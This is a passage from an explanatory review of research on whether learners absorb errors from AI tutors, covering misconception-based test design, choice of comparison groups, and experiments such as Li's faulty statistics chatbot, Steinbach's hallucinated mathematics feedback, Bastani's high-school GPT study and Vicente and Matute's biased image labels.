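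They also split each cohort at its median score. Among students who got a question wrong, those in the higher-scoring half chose the documented misconception more often in 13 of 14 comparisons. On one question about force graphs, 82% of the higher-scoring half's wrong answers in the smaller cohort matched the misconception, compared with 25% of the lower-scoring half's. Students seem to need some understanding of a topic to be wrong about it in a consistent way. If that also holds for tutor errors, students who know almost nothing about a topic may show less uptake than students who half understand it, even though those who know almost nothing accept more of the errors.

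A low D′ is only a reason to look more closely at a question, because a mistake in the answer key also concentrates the "wrong" answers. A high D′ doesn't rule out a misconception, since one wrong idea can fit several options. On two neighbouring questions about a change of direction, 80% and 83% of the smaller cohort's wrong answers matched the same misconception, but the wrong answers were far more scattered on the question where that misconception fitted more options. Even a well-documented shared mistake may have nothing to do with a tutor, so researchers still need a comparison group to tell whether the tutor caused it.

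### Questions that show why an answer is wrong

The Force Concept Inventory, which Deutsch and Oca used to test GPT-5.1, is the best-known example of a test with diagnostic wrong options. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) explains that the developers of such tests study how people interpret and commonly answer each question, and usually base the wrong options on widespread misconceptions. *A three-year comparative study of dominant misconceptions among first-year physics students* (2023) lists codes for these misconceptions, such as "motion implies active force", the belief that a moving object must have something pushing it. Some wrong options have no code, so researchers learn little when a student chooses one.

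An existing concept inventory can save researchers a lot of work if the planted error matches one of its options. But many students already hold common misconceptions before they use the tutor. In *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021), answers to six of the 30 questions split between the correct option and one partially correct option, and choosing the partially correct one may reveal a common misconception. A more unusual error is easier to trace to the tutor, but researchers then have to write their own questions, and students may be less inclined to believe the error.

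Three questions in the Force Concept Inventory are about the equal and opposite forces that act when two cars collide, when one car pushes another, and when two students push off each other. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) notes that the wrong options are also closely matched across the three questions. If a tutor wrongly taught that the heavier car exerts the greater force in a collision, the two questions about pushing could be used as transfer questions.

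*Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020) measures this with a "misconception score", the fraction of a group of related wrong options that a student selects. A student who applied the tutor's rule to all three questions would score 1. A student who repeated it only for the collision would score 1/3, which looks more like remembering an example than holding a misconception.

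Another approach is to ask for more than an answer. Majidy (2024), in *Addressing misconceptions in university physics*, distinguishes misconceptions from gaps in knowledge, while noting that they can overlap. Tiered tests try to separate them. A two-tier question asks for an answer and a reason, a three-tier question adds a confidence rating, and a four-tier question asks for separate ratings for the answer and the reason. For a planted error, the combinations might mean the following:

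| Answer | Reason | Confidence | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target wrong answer | The tutor's false reason | High | The student took up the error |
| Target wrong answer | The tutor's false reason | Low | She remembers the error but doubts it |
| Target wrong answer | Unrelated | Low | She guessed |
| Correct | The tutor's false reason | High | She took up the error, but the question hides it |
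| Wrong | Correct | High | She made a slip, or misread the question |

Both correct and incorrect explanations from a tutor can raise students' confidence, as they did in Teng's trial. Researchers who count only confident wrong answers as misconceptions could therefore find more misconceptions after a planted error even if the students' answers had not changed. Comparing these students with others who read a correct explanation would reduce this problem, since the other students' confidence has probably risen too.

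### Wrong rules in written work

Multiple-choice tests can reveal only the mistakes that their writers anticipated. In arithmetic, researchers can often work out a student's rule from her written answers. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil who added 328 and 917 and got 1,345, which is 100 too many. The pupil carried 1 from the units to the tens correctly, but added it again in the hundreds. They suggest that a child who keeps track of carrying on her fingers might make this mistake by forgetting to fold the finger back down. Researchers can test such a diagnosis by predicting the pupil's answers to new problems. For 446 + 815, this pupil should answer 1,361 instead of the correct 1,261.

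Another of their pupils had spent much of the school year with a teacher who thought his mistakes were random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one, so he added 87 and 93 and got 11. On a word problem that required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he chose the right sum but applied the same faulty rule and wrote 3,191. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. A low score, and even the marked answers, had made a consistent wrong procedure look like confusion.

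Brown and Burton developed this approach in a 1978 paper that treats such rules as "bugs", small changes to a correct procedure. VanLehn (1987), in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, distinguishes bugs from slips such as 7 − 3 = 5, which experts also make. If a student makes no slips, the buggy procedure should reproduce every digit of her answers. Researchers found 76 different subtraction bugs in the work of thousands of students.

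This is very strong evidence that a student follows a particular rule, but VanLehn reports that bugs can appear and disappear within a single test. One student handled the same borrowing difficulty in three ways on one page, one of them correct. VanLehn attributes this to students getting stuck on an incomplete procedure and improvising, not always in the same way. A tutor that leaves out or garbles a step could therefore do lasting damage that shows up as several different wrong answers, and counting only one target wrong answer would miss some of it.

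### Right answers that hide a wrong reason

Some students always borrow from the leftmost column when they subtract. For 65 − 19 they get 46, which is correct because the leftmost column is the right one to borrow from. For 365 − 109 they get 166 instead of 256. VanLehn found that the textbooks his students used had introduced borrowing with two-column problems only, so the examples fitted both the right rule and the wrong one. These students could have learned the wrong rule from teaching that contained no errors, and could have got full marks on a test made up of problems like those in the lesson.

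Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, measured how often students reach the right answer through flawed reasoning on Eedi, a mathematics platform that asks students to explain their answers. This happened in 343 (1.6%) of 20,964 expert-labelled responses to 15 questions. Two questions accounted for 71% of these cases. One was (−8) − (−5), for which a student might explain that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. By contrast, hardly anyone solved 2y = 24 correctly with flawed reasoning, presumably because few mistakes lead to 12.

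The overall rate of 1.6% is reassuring only for tests that avoid questions where a mistake leads to the correct answer. A planted error of the "right answer, wrong reason" kind deliberately creates this problem. Imran and Bulathwela recommend that question writers check whether a known mistake gives the correct answer, and change the numbers if it does. Researchers studying uptake need to do the same check for the error they plant.

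The other remedy is to read students' explanations, but these are often too short. In a companion paper, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) report an average length of 16 words. They adopt school examiners' distinction between marks for the answer and marks for the method, and add a category for explanations too brief to judge. For doubtful cases, they suggest a variant problem on which the suspected rule would fail, which is in effect a transfer question. They have generated such questions for seven responses but have not yet tried them on students.

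They also tested whether AI could read the responses and find the hidden misconceptions. An older kind of model, trained on labelled responses, found 57% of them. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, found 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound. Since sound reasoning is far more common, this means about eight false alarms for each genuine case. The flags would be nearly useless to a teacher without a follow-up question.

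Such a coder is less of a problem in an experiment, because many of its false alarms cancel out when researchers compare groups. Suppose two groups get equally many right answers, but an extra 20% of the exposed students are right for the tutor's false reason. The coder would flag 84% of those extra students, but would have flagged 18% of them even if their reasoning had been sound. The measured difference would be 0.20 × (0.84 − 0.18), or about 13 percentage points instead of 20. Researchers can correct for this if they know the two error rates and the rates are the same in both groups. They should also keep the coder, whether human or AI, from knowing which group each student was in.

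### Choosing the comparison group

The measured uptake depends on which students the exposed group is compared with. Suppose that 40% of students choose the target wrong answer after a wrong explanation, 30% after no explanation and 10% after a correct one. The uptake is 30 percentage points compared with a correct explanation, but only 10 compared with no explanation. The other 20 points are missed corrections, because those students already had the wrong idea and a correct explanation would have removed it.

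Comparing students who received incorrect explanations with students who received correct ones shows what students lose when the tutor is wrong instead of right, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay for greater accuracy. It doesn't show how many students acquired a new misconception. To measure that, it is better to compare them with a group that does the same practice with the same tutor but gets no explanation of the concept in question.

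Comparing students who used the tutor with students who had none shows whether they would be better off without it, which is useful to a school deciding whether to buy it. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the error, because the groups also differ in practice, time and motivation. A tutor could teach some students a misconception and still raise the average score because its other explanations were useful. It could also lower scores by wasting students' time, without teaching them anything false.

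Researchers can separate these effects by using several comparison groups. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), 400 adults practised setting up constraint equations with one of four types of feedback. The baseline group received simple corrections, which should produce substantial learning when combined with practice. A second group received generic explanations, a standard method in educational technology. A third received the generic explanations plus an AI-written account of their own mistakes, and a fourth received guided questions from an AI tutor. Researchers can compare these groups to see what each form of help adds. An experiment on errors could add a group whose explanations are identical to another group's except for one false claim.

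A false claim may make a lesson harder to follow, even when the rest of the wording is identical. A study can allow for this by giving every student an error, but on different topics. Half of them might get a false account of confidence intervals and half a false account of p-values, and all of them would take both tests. Each half then serves as the comparison group for the other. Because every student had a faulty tutor, general confusion or distrust would not easily explain a difference in how often the two halves choose the wrong answers that match each false account.

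### Why accepters and noticers are a misleading comparison

Anyone with chat logs and test scores can compare the students who accepted an error with those who noticed it. Students sort themselves into these two groups and differ before the error appears, so a difference in their later answers may not come from believing the error, even though both groups saw the same message.

Li and colleagues ran an experiment with a statistics chatbot that made errors. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report the errors. People who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. Some participants saw no need to check a reply unless it conflicted with what they already knew, so those who knew little had less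 reason to check. Most of these characteristics could affect a test score by themselves. For example, a student who struggles with English may misread a test question whatever the tutor told her.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose exposed group A from the first example has 100 students, 40 well prepared and 60 not. Without the planted error, none of the well-prepared students and a quarter of the others would choose the target wrong answer, a total of 15, the same as in the comparison group. Suppose also that 16 of the well-prepared students and 4 of the others notice the error, and that it doesn't affect their answers.

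| Students in group A | Would have chosen the target wrong answer without the error | Chose it after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 who noticed | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| 80 who accepted | 14 (17.5%) | 34 (42.5%) |
| All 100 | 15 (15%) | 35 (35%) |

Researchers can observe only the right-hand column. Comparing accepters with noticers gives a difference of 37.5 points, but the error changed the accepters' answers by only 25 points. The other 12.5 points come from differences in preparation and would appear even if the planted error had no effect. Comparing accepters with the whole comparison group gives 27.5 points, which is also too high because that group includes well-prepared students who would have noticed the error.

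A test before the tutoring lets researchers compare students who accepted an error with students who noticed it and started with similar knowledge. It can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how tired or hurried a student was. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference in what they call a quasi-experimental setting, and concluded that undetected errors harmed learning. Such methods can make the assumptions explicit and adjust for known differences, but the conclusion still depends on having measured the important ones.

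Researchers can randomly assign who sees an error but not who believes it, so they compare everyone in the exposed group with everyone in the comparison group. Students who notice the error have to stay in the exposed group, because the comparison group contains students who would also have noticed it, and nobody can identify them. For group A, this gives 35 − 15, the original 20 points. That difference is the average effect of showing students the error, including those who noticed it.

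### Estimating the effect on students who accepted the error

The 20 points understate what happened to the students who believed the tutor, because they are spread over the whole group. If a is the share of exposed students who accept the error, then

overall effect = a × effect on accepters + (1 − a) × effect on noticers

If the error has no effect on noticers, the last term is zero. With 80% acceptance, the effect on accepters is then 20 / 0.8, or 25 points, which is the correct figure in the table above. The calculation doesn't compare accepters with noticers, so it avoids the distortion from preparation. However, it assumes that the error can change students' later answers only if they accept it.

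This assumption can be wrong in either direction. A student may notice that something is wrong without working out what is right, and later remember only the tutor's sentence. If students who noticed became 10 points more likely to choose the target wrong answer, they would contribute 2 of the 20 points, and the effect on accepters would be 22.5 points. Noticing could also help, as Herklotz and colleagues suggest that students who confidently notice an error may learn more from the extra time they spend on the question. If students who noticed became 5 points less likely to choose the target wrong answer, the effect on accepters would be just over 26 points.

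The assumption is harder to defend for overall scores, because a student who spots an error may still lose time and confidence over it and then get the question wrong in some other way. Dividing group A's 15-point loss of correct answers by 0.8 gives an estimated loss of almost 19 points for accepters, but if noticers also lost 15 points, accepters lost only 15. Confusion is more likely to make a student miss the correct answer than choose the tutor's particular wrong one, so the calculation is safer when researchers apply it to the target wrong answer.

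Estimating the effect on students who believed the error also requires an accurate acceptance rate. Suppose the log records 80% of students as accepting the error because they didn't object, but a quarter of them noticed it and kept quiet. True acceptance is then 60%, and the effect on the students who believed the error is about 33 points rather than 25. If few students use the report button, the error will therefore tend to look less harmful to those who believed it than it was.

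## Test results after tutoring that contained errors

Two experiments on faulty tutors, both in the proceedings of a July 2025 conference in Palermo, seem to conflict. Li and colleagues found that people who encountered errors from a statistics chatbot got at most half as many practice problems right as people who did not. But in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, learners improved more after mathematics feedback that was wrong every time than after no feedback. Nagashima and colleagues cite the mathematics result as a sign that errors are not inherently harmful and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them.

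The results conflict less than they seem to, because Li's team counted correct answers while participants still had the chatbot, whereas Steinbach's team measured improvement from before practice to after it. The two teams also used different comparison groups.

### Practice scores with a faulty chatbot

Li and colleagues recruited 177 college students and adult learners to study introductory statistics on a site resembling the online course platform Coursera. While working through practice problems, participants could ask for help from a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make a specific factual error relevant to the topic. Participants could check its replies in an online textbook or through a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems with them. According to Stevens, participants averaged 25% to 30% accuracy on the practice problems when they encountered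 errors. The group that encountered none scored 60% to 66% on the same problems.

The gap is therefore somewhere between 30 and 41 percentage points, which is very large for an educational experiment. But participants had the chatbot beside them as they worked, so a wrong answer may simply be one they copied. A simple model shows how little such a gap need have to do with learning. Suppose that participants take the chatbot's answer on a share k of the problems, where they are right if it is right and wrong if it is wrong. On the others they work alone and are right with probability p. Then

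accuracy without errors = k + (1 − k)p

accuracy with errors = (1 − k)p

and the gap between the groups is exactly k. With the midpoints of the reported ranges, 63% and 27.5%, k is about 36% and p about 43%. If nobody had learned anything from the chatbot, true or false, and the people who copied were otherwise like the rest, both groups would score 43% on a test without it. The gap would disappear.

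The participants probably did learn something, and some may have kept the errors for weeks, which is also compatible with the practice scores. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that undetected errors harmed "learning outcomes", but neither the abstract nor the university's release mentions a later test without the chatbot. The 25–30% figure is best read as evidence that participants accepted the errors.

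Participants reported about 15% of the errors but got 25% to 30% of the problems right, so they probably accepted fewer errors than the reporting rate suggests. If each problem came with one error, they answered at least a tenth of the problems correctly without reporting an error. Some may have trusted the textbook more than the chatbot without deciding that the chatbot was wrong.

Li and colleagues call their setting "quasi-experimental", which usually means that researchers compare people who were exposed to something with people who were not, without assigning them entirely at random. They don't explain in the abstract which part of the design wasn't random. Participants may have chosen when to consult the chatbot, in which case someone who never asked about a topic never saw the error in it. People who ask more often probably find the material harder, and would have got more problems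 wrong even without the errors. But differences in preparation would have to be enormous to produce a gap of 30 points or more alone, so the errors probably caused most of it.

Practice accuracy dropped more among women and among participants with less prior knowledge of statistics. Tiffany Li, an assistant professor at Stevens and the paper's first author, suggests in the release that teachers might save such chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. This is a sensible way to reduce acceptance of errors, but it may do less to reduce uptake if students need some understanding of a topic before they can be consistently wrong about it, as the physics data from Botswana suggest.

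Undetected errors also lowered participants' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to do the work. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, misleading explanations made medical students more confident, but confidence in an answer is different from confidence in oneself. A student may be sure of an answer because the tutor supplied it, then blame herself when it turns out to be wrong. This could explain the drop in self-efficacy if the site marked participants' answers as they practised, though the marks would also have warned them of a problem.

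### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

In a preregistered experiment, Steinbach and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Every group worked on twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives. The first group received accurate feedback written by a language model. Half of the feedback messages contained errors in the second group, and all of them did in the third. The fourth group got no feedback. The errors were hallucinations, which are false statements that language models produce by themselves. For each lesson, learners answered the same two questions before and after the practice, and the researchers measured the rise in their average score.

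Scores rose significantly in both the group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than the learners without feedback. The learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and felt more confused than those without feedback. The more errors learners received, the less accurate they thought the feedback was.

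Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about it. Teachers sometimes use worked examples with deliberate errors for a similar reason. The explanation is consistent with the extra time and the low accuracy ratings, but the experiment did not separate it from other explanations. The extra time might have helped these learners whatever they were reading. Comparing them with a group that spent the same time on the problems without any feedback would show how much.

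The list of significant gains does not include the group with errors in half of its feedback. Whether errors simply did harm or simply provoked thought, this group should have finished between the other two feedback groups. It could have finished last of the three because learners soon stop believing feedback that is always wrong, whereas learners whose feedback is right half the time have to work out which half. But chance could also explain the missing result. If all three kinds of feedback helped equally, and each comparison with the no-feedback group had an 80% probability of reaching significance, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one of the three comparisons fell short.

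The abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the feedback. In the results, the group with constant errors rated its feedback as more useful than the accurate and half-accurate groups rated theirs. But two sentences from the end, the abstract states that perceived usefulness "declined with more hallucinations". The later statement is probably right, because it matches the accuracy ratings and Steinbach and colleagues base their closing argument on it. They argue that ratings and learning can diverge, so researchers should test learners as well as ask for their opinions.

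### Whether the learners also saw the right answer

The result would be much less surprising if learners saw the correct answer next to the wrong explanation. A learner who reads that x is 4, types 4 and sees the program mark it wrong gets a correction along with the error. It is unclear from the abstract whether this happened, but an earlier experiment by two members of the same team shows how it could have.

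Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They answered three questions, practised on five problems, then answered the same three questions again. During practice, some could read worked solutions by human tutors, others could read worked solutions by an early version of ChatGPT, and a control group had none. Even the control group was told whether each answer was right, and could ask for the final answer and paste it in to move on.

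If Steinbach and colleagues kept that arrangement, every learner who received faulty feedback could have discovered the error within seconds. This would explain the confusion and the extra time. It would also limit how far the results apply to ordinary chatbots, which rarely come with an answer key.

But seeing the answers would not explain why learners who got constant errors did better than those who got no feedback, because the no-feedback group would have seen the same marks and answers. So something in the faulty messages, or in the learners' response to them, must have helped. In the 2024 experiment, people who also had ChatGPT's solutions gained significantly more than the control group, which had only the marks and answers, but those solutions were all correct because Pardos and Bhandari had removed the faulty ones. ChatGPT's hints failed their quality checks on 32% of problems.

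The messages may have been mostly right. Pardos and Bhandari rejected a solution if the final answer or any of the work shown was wrong. A solution with five good steps and one bad one would contain an error under a similar standard, so "errors in 100% of the feedback" need not mean that 100% of the content was false. A learner who had forgotten how to rearrange an equation could still learn the method from a solution that got the arithmetic wrong. Steinbach and colleagues list separating types of error as a task for future research.

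### What repeated test questions can show

Using the same questions before and after practice rules out an easier second test as the reason for a change in scores. The no-feedback group also saw the questions twice, so repetition alone doesn't explain why other groups gained more.

However, a learner can improve on a repeated question without understanding much. She may remember getting it wrong and look out for that kind of problem during practice, or she may recognise it and recall a procedure that suits it. Each lesson has only two questions, so one lucky guess raises her score for that lesson by 50 percentage points. A correct answer to a transfer question would be better evidence that she had learned the concept.

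Gain scores are also a poor way to find a learned error. If a learner answers 7 before the practice and 9 after it, and both are wrong, her gain is zero. It remains zero even if 9 is exactly what the tutor's false rule produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faulty feedback changes a group's answers like this:

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 50% |
| Target wrong answer | 5% | 20% |
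| Other wrong answers | 55% | 30% |

A group's average score can rise by 10 points, which researchers would report as a learning gain, while the tutor's wrong answer goes from 5% to 20% of responses. If that answer stayed at 5% in a comparison group, uptake of the error would be 15 points, more than the 10-point gain in correct answers. Steinbach and colleagues found a rise in average scores, which doesn't rule out a pattern like this.

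Neither Steinbach's abstract nor the abstract and release for Li's study reports how many wrong answers matched the tutor's error. Li and colleagues could have counted them fairly easily because they had designed the errors themselves. Steinbach and colleagues would have needed to do more work, because a language model produced their errors. They would have had to work out what each error implied for the test questions, and an arithmetic slip often implies nothing about them.

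### Comparing the two experiments

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 177 college students and adults | 252 learners |
| Subject | Introductory statistics | Mathematics problems |
| Errors | Factual errors that the researchers designed | A language model's own errors, in none, half or all of the feedback |
| Assignment | Quasi-experimental | Random |
| Outcome | Accuracy on practice problems, with the chatbot available | Improvement on repeated questions |
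| Main comparison | Chatbot without errors | No feedback |
| Result | 25–30% correct, against 60–66% | More improvement with constant errors than with no feedback |

The difference in comparison groups alone could explain why the results seem to conflict. If average gains were 2 points with no feedback, 8 with faulty feedback and 14 with accurate feedback, faulty feedback would be better than none but 6 points worse than accurate feedback. The figures from Li's study compare faulty feedback with accurate feedback, while Steinbach's headline result compares faulty feedback with none. Steinbach and colleagues also had an accurate-feedback group, but their abstract doesn't directly compare it with the group that had constant errors.

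The experiment might also have been too small to show that difference clearly. With about 63 learners in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups is about ±0.35 standard deviations around the estimate. A loss of 0.25 standard deviations, which teachers would care about, could easily go undetected.

Groups of 63 would, however, detect a fall as large as the 35 points in Li's study about 97% of the time on the final test, even if scores varied as widely as possible. Scores from 0 to 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50, so a 35-point fall is at least 0.7 standard deviations. If constant errors had lowered learners' final scores that much, those learners would hardly have outperformed people with no feedback. Either these errors were less damaging than the statistics errors, or most of the damage that Li and colleagues measured depends on having the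 chatbot available.

Both are plausible. Learners can check much of school mathematics themselves. One problem that Pardos and Bhandari used has the equation 5y + 3 = 10y − 4. If a tutor claims that y = 1 solves it, learners can substitute 1 and find that the left side is 8 and the right side is 6. They have no such check for a false statement about what a confidence interval means. Li's chatbot also sounded eloquent and confident, and some participants assumed that it knew better than they did.

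The number of errors matters too, and constant errors may be safer than occasional ones. Learners who got twelve faulty messages in a row had good reason to become suspicious by the third or fourth. A tutor that was wrong 7% of the time, the rate that Herklotz and colleagues found for GPT-4 in Munich, would give 42% of learners no errors in twelve messages. Most of the others would see a single error among correct explanations. The group with constant errors therefore least resembles a class using a real tutor.

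Prior knowledge is harder to use as an explanation. In Li's study, people who knew less lost more. In Steinbach's study, learners with high prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much they gained. This is weak evidence that prior knowledge doesn't matter, because the groups were small. If researchers split each group of 63 in half by prior knowledge, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the halves only if the effect of feedback differed by about one standard deviation. Steinbach and colleagues also used the pre-test both to measure prior knowledge and to calculate gains. A learner who got everything right on the pre-test had no room to improve, so her low gain is little evidence of how the feedback affected her.

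The difference in outcome measures is probably the most important of these. Li's practice scores would fall even if learners copied errors and forgot them an hour later, and Steinbach's gains could rise if learners rejected the errors or took up only a few. An experiment would show how much of the 35-point gap remains if it gave Li's planted errors to randomly chosen students and then tested them without the chatbot.

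### Lower scores from leaning on the tutor

A large experiment in a Turkish high school shows that practice scores can be poor predictors of unaided exam scores. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students different kinds of help with mathematics. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher lectured and solved examples, and the students practised with whatever help their group had, then took an exam without laptops, books or notes. The exam problems were conceptually identical to the practice problems. Both counted towards the students' grades, and independent graders marked them.

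One group practised with textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, a GPT-4 chat program much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but also had the correct solutions and hidden instructions to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

| | Practice, compared with textbook group | Exam, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
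| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These changes are relative, so if the textbook group had averaged 50 out of 100 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged 41.5. The students with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

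Bastani and colleagues blame students' reliance on the program, which they used as a "crutch" instead of working out the problems themselves. The chat logs support this explanation, since most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer. They therefore got little practice at solving the problems and were poorly prepared for the exam.

Relying on an AI tutor for answers could lower students' exam scores even if every answer were correct, and students would be even more tempted to rely on an accurate tutor. If exam marks fall after a school introduces an AI tutor, the school therefore can't conclude that students have learned the tutor's errors.

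GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. It often made errors of logic and arithmetic, and students copied the wrong answers onto their practice sheets. A program that is right about half the time can still raise practice scores if students would solve fewer than half of the problems alone. The 17% loss could therefore reflect some students learning wrong methods, as well as the effect of missed practice.

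GPT Tutor's better result doesn't show whether less reliance or fewer errors protected the students, because the researchers changed both at once. GPT Tutor withheld answers, which reduces reliance, and had the correct solutions, which reduces errors. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with a program that gives hints but has no solutions to work from, and one with a program that gives answers that are always correct.

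The exam papers could also help show whether students learned GPT Base's errors, since each exam problem matched the concept of a practice problem. If students had only missed out on practice, their scores should have fallen about as much on problems that GPT Base usually solved as on those it usually got wrong. If they had learned its errors, the losses should have been concentrated on the problems it got wrong, and their written work should have contained its false steps. Only errors of logic could have had this effect, because a student who copies 7 + 8 = 16 from a tutor's solution gets that problem wrong but is unlikely to learn a wrong rule for addition.

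Reliance may well explain more of the loss than uptake does. To adopt a wrong method, a student has to read the explanation and make some sense of it. A student who scrolls to the last line and copies the number has accepted the tutor's answer but has barely seen the faulty reasoning. Heavy copying may even keep students from learning the tutor's misconceptions, just as it keeps them from learning from its correct explanations.

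Reliance also affects how to interpret Li's study. Both of her groups had a chatbot, so access to one doesn't explain the gap between them. But the group whose chatbot made no errors may have reached 60–66% partly by copying correct answers. In an exam without the chatbot, those participants would lose that help and participants who had copied errors would stop copying them, so the gap could narrow even if no one's beliefs about statistics had changed.

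### Tutors that express doubt or give shorter replies

If both copying and errors do harm, a chatbot that makes students less willing to follow it might help. In a 2026 paper on imperfect chatbots, Li and colleagues again used a quasi-experimental design to test two changes to a chatbot for science and mathematics learners. One version always expressed uncertainty, and another gave less wordy replies.

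Constant uncertainty reduced how often learners adopted the chatbot's incorrect responses, but its effects on learning were mixed. This is the clearest sign so far that learners can accept fewer errors without reliably learning more.

The likely reason is that when a chatbot always sounds unsure, students can't use its tone to tell which replies are wrong. In signal detection terms, constant hedging can make a student more ready to reject explanations but not better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. The student in the earlier example has a tutor that is wrong 7% of the time, and she accepts 52% of its wrong explanations and rejects 1% of its correct ones. If constant hedging made her as suspicious as the engineering students at Duke, who accepted 8% of wrong solutions and rejected 21% of correct ones, then out of every 100 explanations she would accept about three fewer wrong ones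 and reject about 19 more correct ones. Whether she would learn more overall depends on how much harm each error does and on what she does after rejecting an explanation.

Li and colleagues similarly call for more credible signals of uncertainty and for ways to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A student who distrusts the chatbot may be better off if they open the textbook instead, but not if they guess.

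Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies, probably because a gap in an argument is easier to see when there are fewer sentences around it. There is no obvious reason why brevity should help them detect a plain factual error. Learners with the less wordy chatbot also did not make more use of other resources, though a student who spots a fallacy often has to look elsewhere to find out what is true.

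## Whether people repeat an AI's error after it is gone

A student who copies a chatbot's error may drop it once she works alone. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and look for the same error in her own answers. The clearest experiments use pictures and labels rather than taught concepts.

### An AI that was always wrong about one type of image

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and a simple way to diagnose it. Participants looked at images of tissue, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells. An image was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light, with the colours reversed for half of the participants. Everyone practised first, and the researchers excluded anyone who still made more than one mistake in six after a second attempt.

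Some participants then worked with a simulated AI that displayed a label above each image. The label was correct for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten that had 40% dark cells.

| Share of dark cells | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| AI's label | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |

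Among the 169 psychology students in Experiment 1, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten images, compared with 0.69 for those working alone. The labels were on the screen while students classified the images, so this difference measures acceptance.

Experiment 2 added an unaided test. The final sample consisted of 199 people from an online panel, and a random 100 of them had the AI for the first 60 images. Everyone then classified 25 more images alone, five of which had 40% dark cells. These are the error rates for the images with 40% dark cells:

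| | First 60 images | Next 25 images, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI at first | 35% | 18% |
| Never had the AI | 6% | 5% |

There were only two labels, so every mistake on these images matched the AI's. Uptake was therefore 18 − 5 = 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 20), a little under half the 29-point difference while the AI was present.

Careless looking can't explain these errors. Images with 60% dark cells are as close to the 50% dividing line as images with 40%, but people who had used the AI mislabelled only 2% of the 60% images when they worked alone, compared with 3% in the other group. Vicente and Matute also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct label and which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI gave 58% of these the label it had wrongly given to the 40% images, compared with 43%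 in the other group.

Error rates probably differed widely between people around the 18% average. If everyone who had used the AI had the same 18% chance of a mistake on each of the five images, the standard deviation of their individual error rates would be about 17 percentage points, but it was 31. Most of them probably made few or none of these mistakes, while a minority made the AI's mistake repeatedly, as someone with a misconception would.

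In Experiment 3, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without it, and the order varied. On-screen messages showed them whether the AI was on or off.

| | First 40 images | Next 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

This time errors fell only slightly after the AI was removed, and the drop was not statistically significant. Compared with people who had not yet used the AI, uptake was 26 points, twice that in Experiment 2. One possible reason is that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the images instead of a sixth, so its error made up more of what participants saw.

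People who worked alone first still repeated the AI's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to resist. They got 93% of the critical images right by themselves and then 37% of them wrong with the AI. The experiment ended there, so it is unclear whether their earlier practice would have helped them recover once the AI was off again.

In Experiment 2, 58% of participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, as did about 81% of all participants in Experiment 3. But the question was about errors in general, and someone may notice a few odd labels without working out that they all belong to one type of image.

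The researchers consider two explanations for the repeated errors. Participants may have got used to reading the label and needed time to start examining the images again, or they may have learned a new dividing line between positive and negative. If they only needed time, their errors should have declined as they worked through the unaided images, but the errors did not decline significantly in Experiment 3. Participants' tendency to favor one label on the evenly split images also suggests that they learned a new dividing line.

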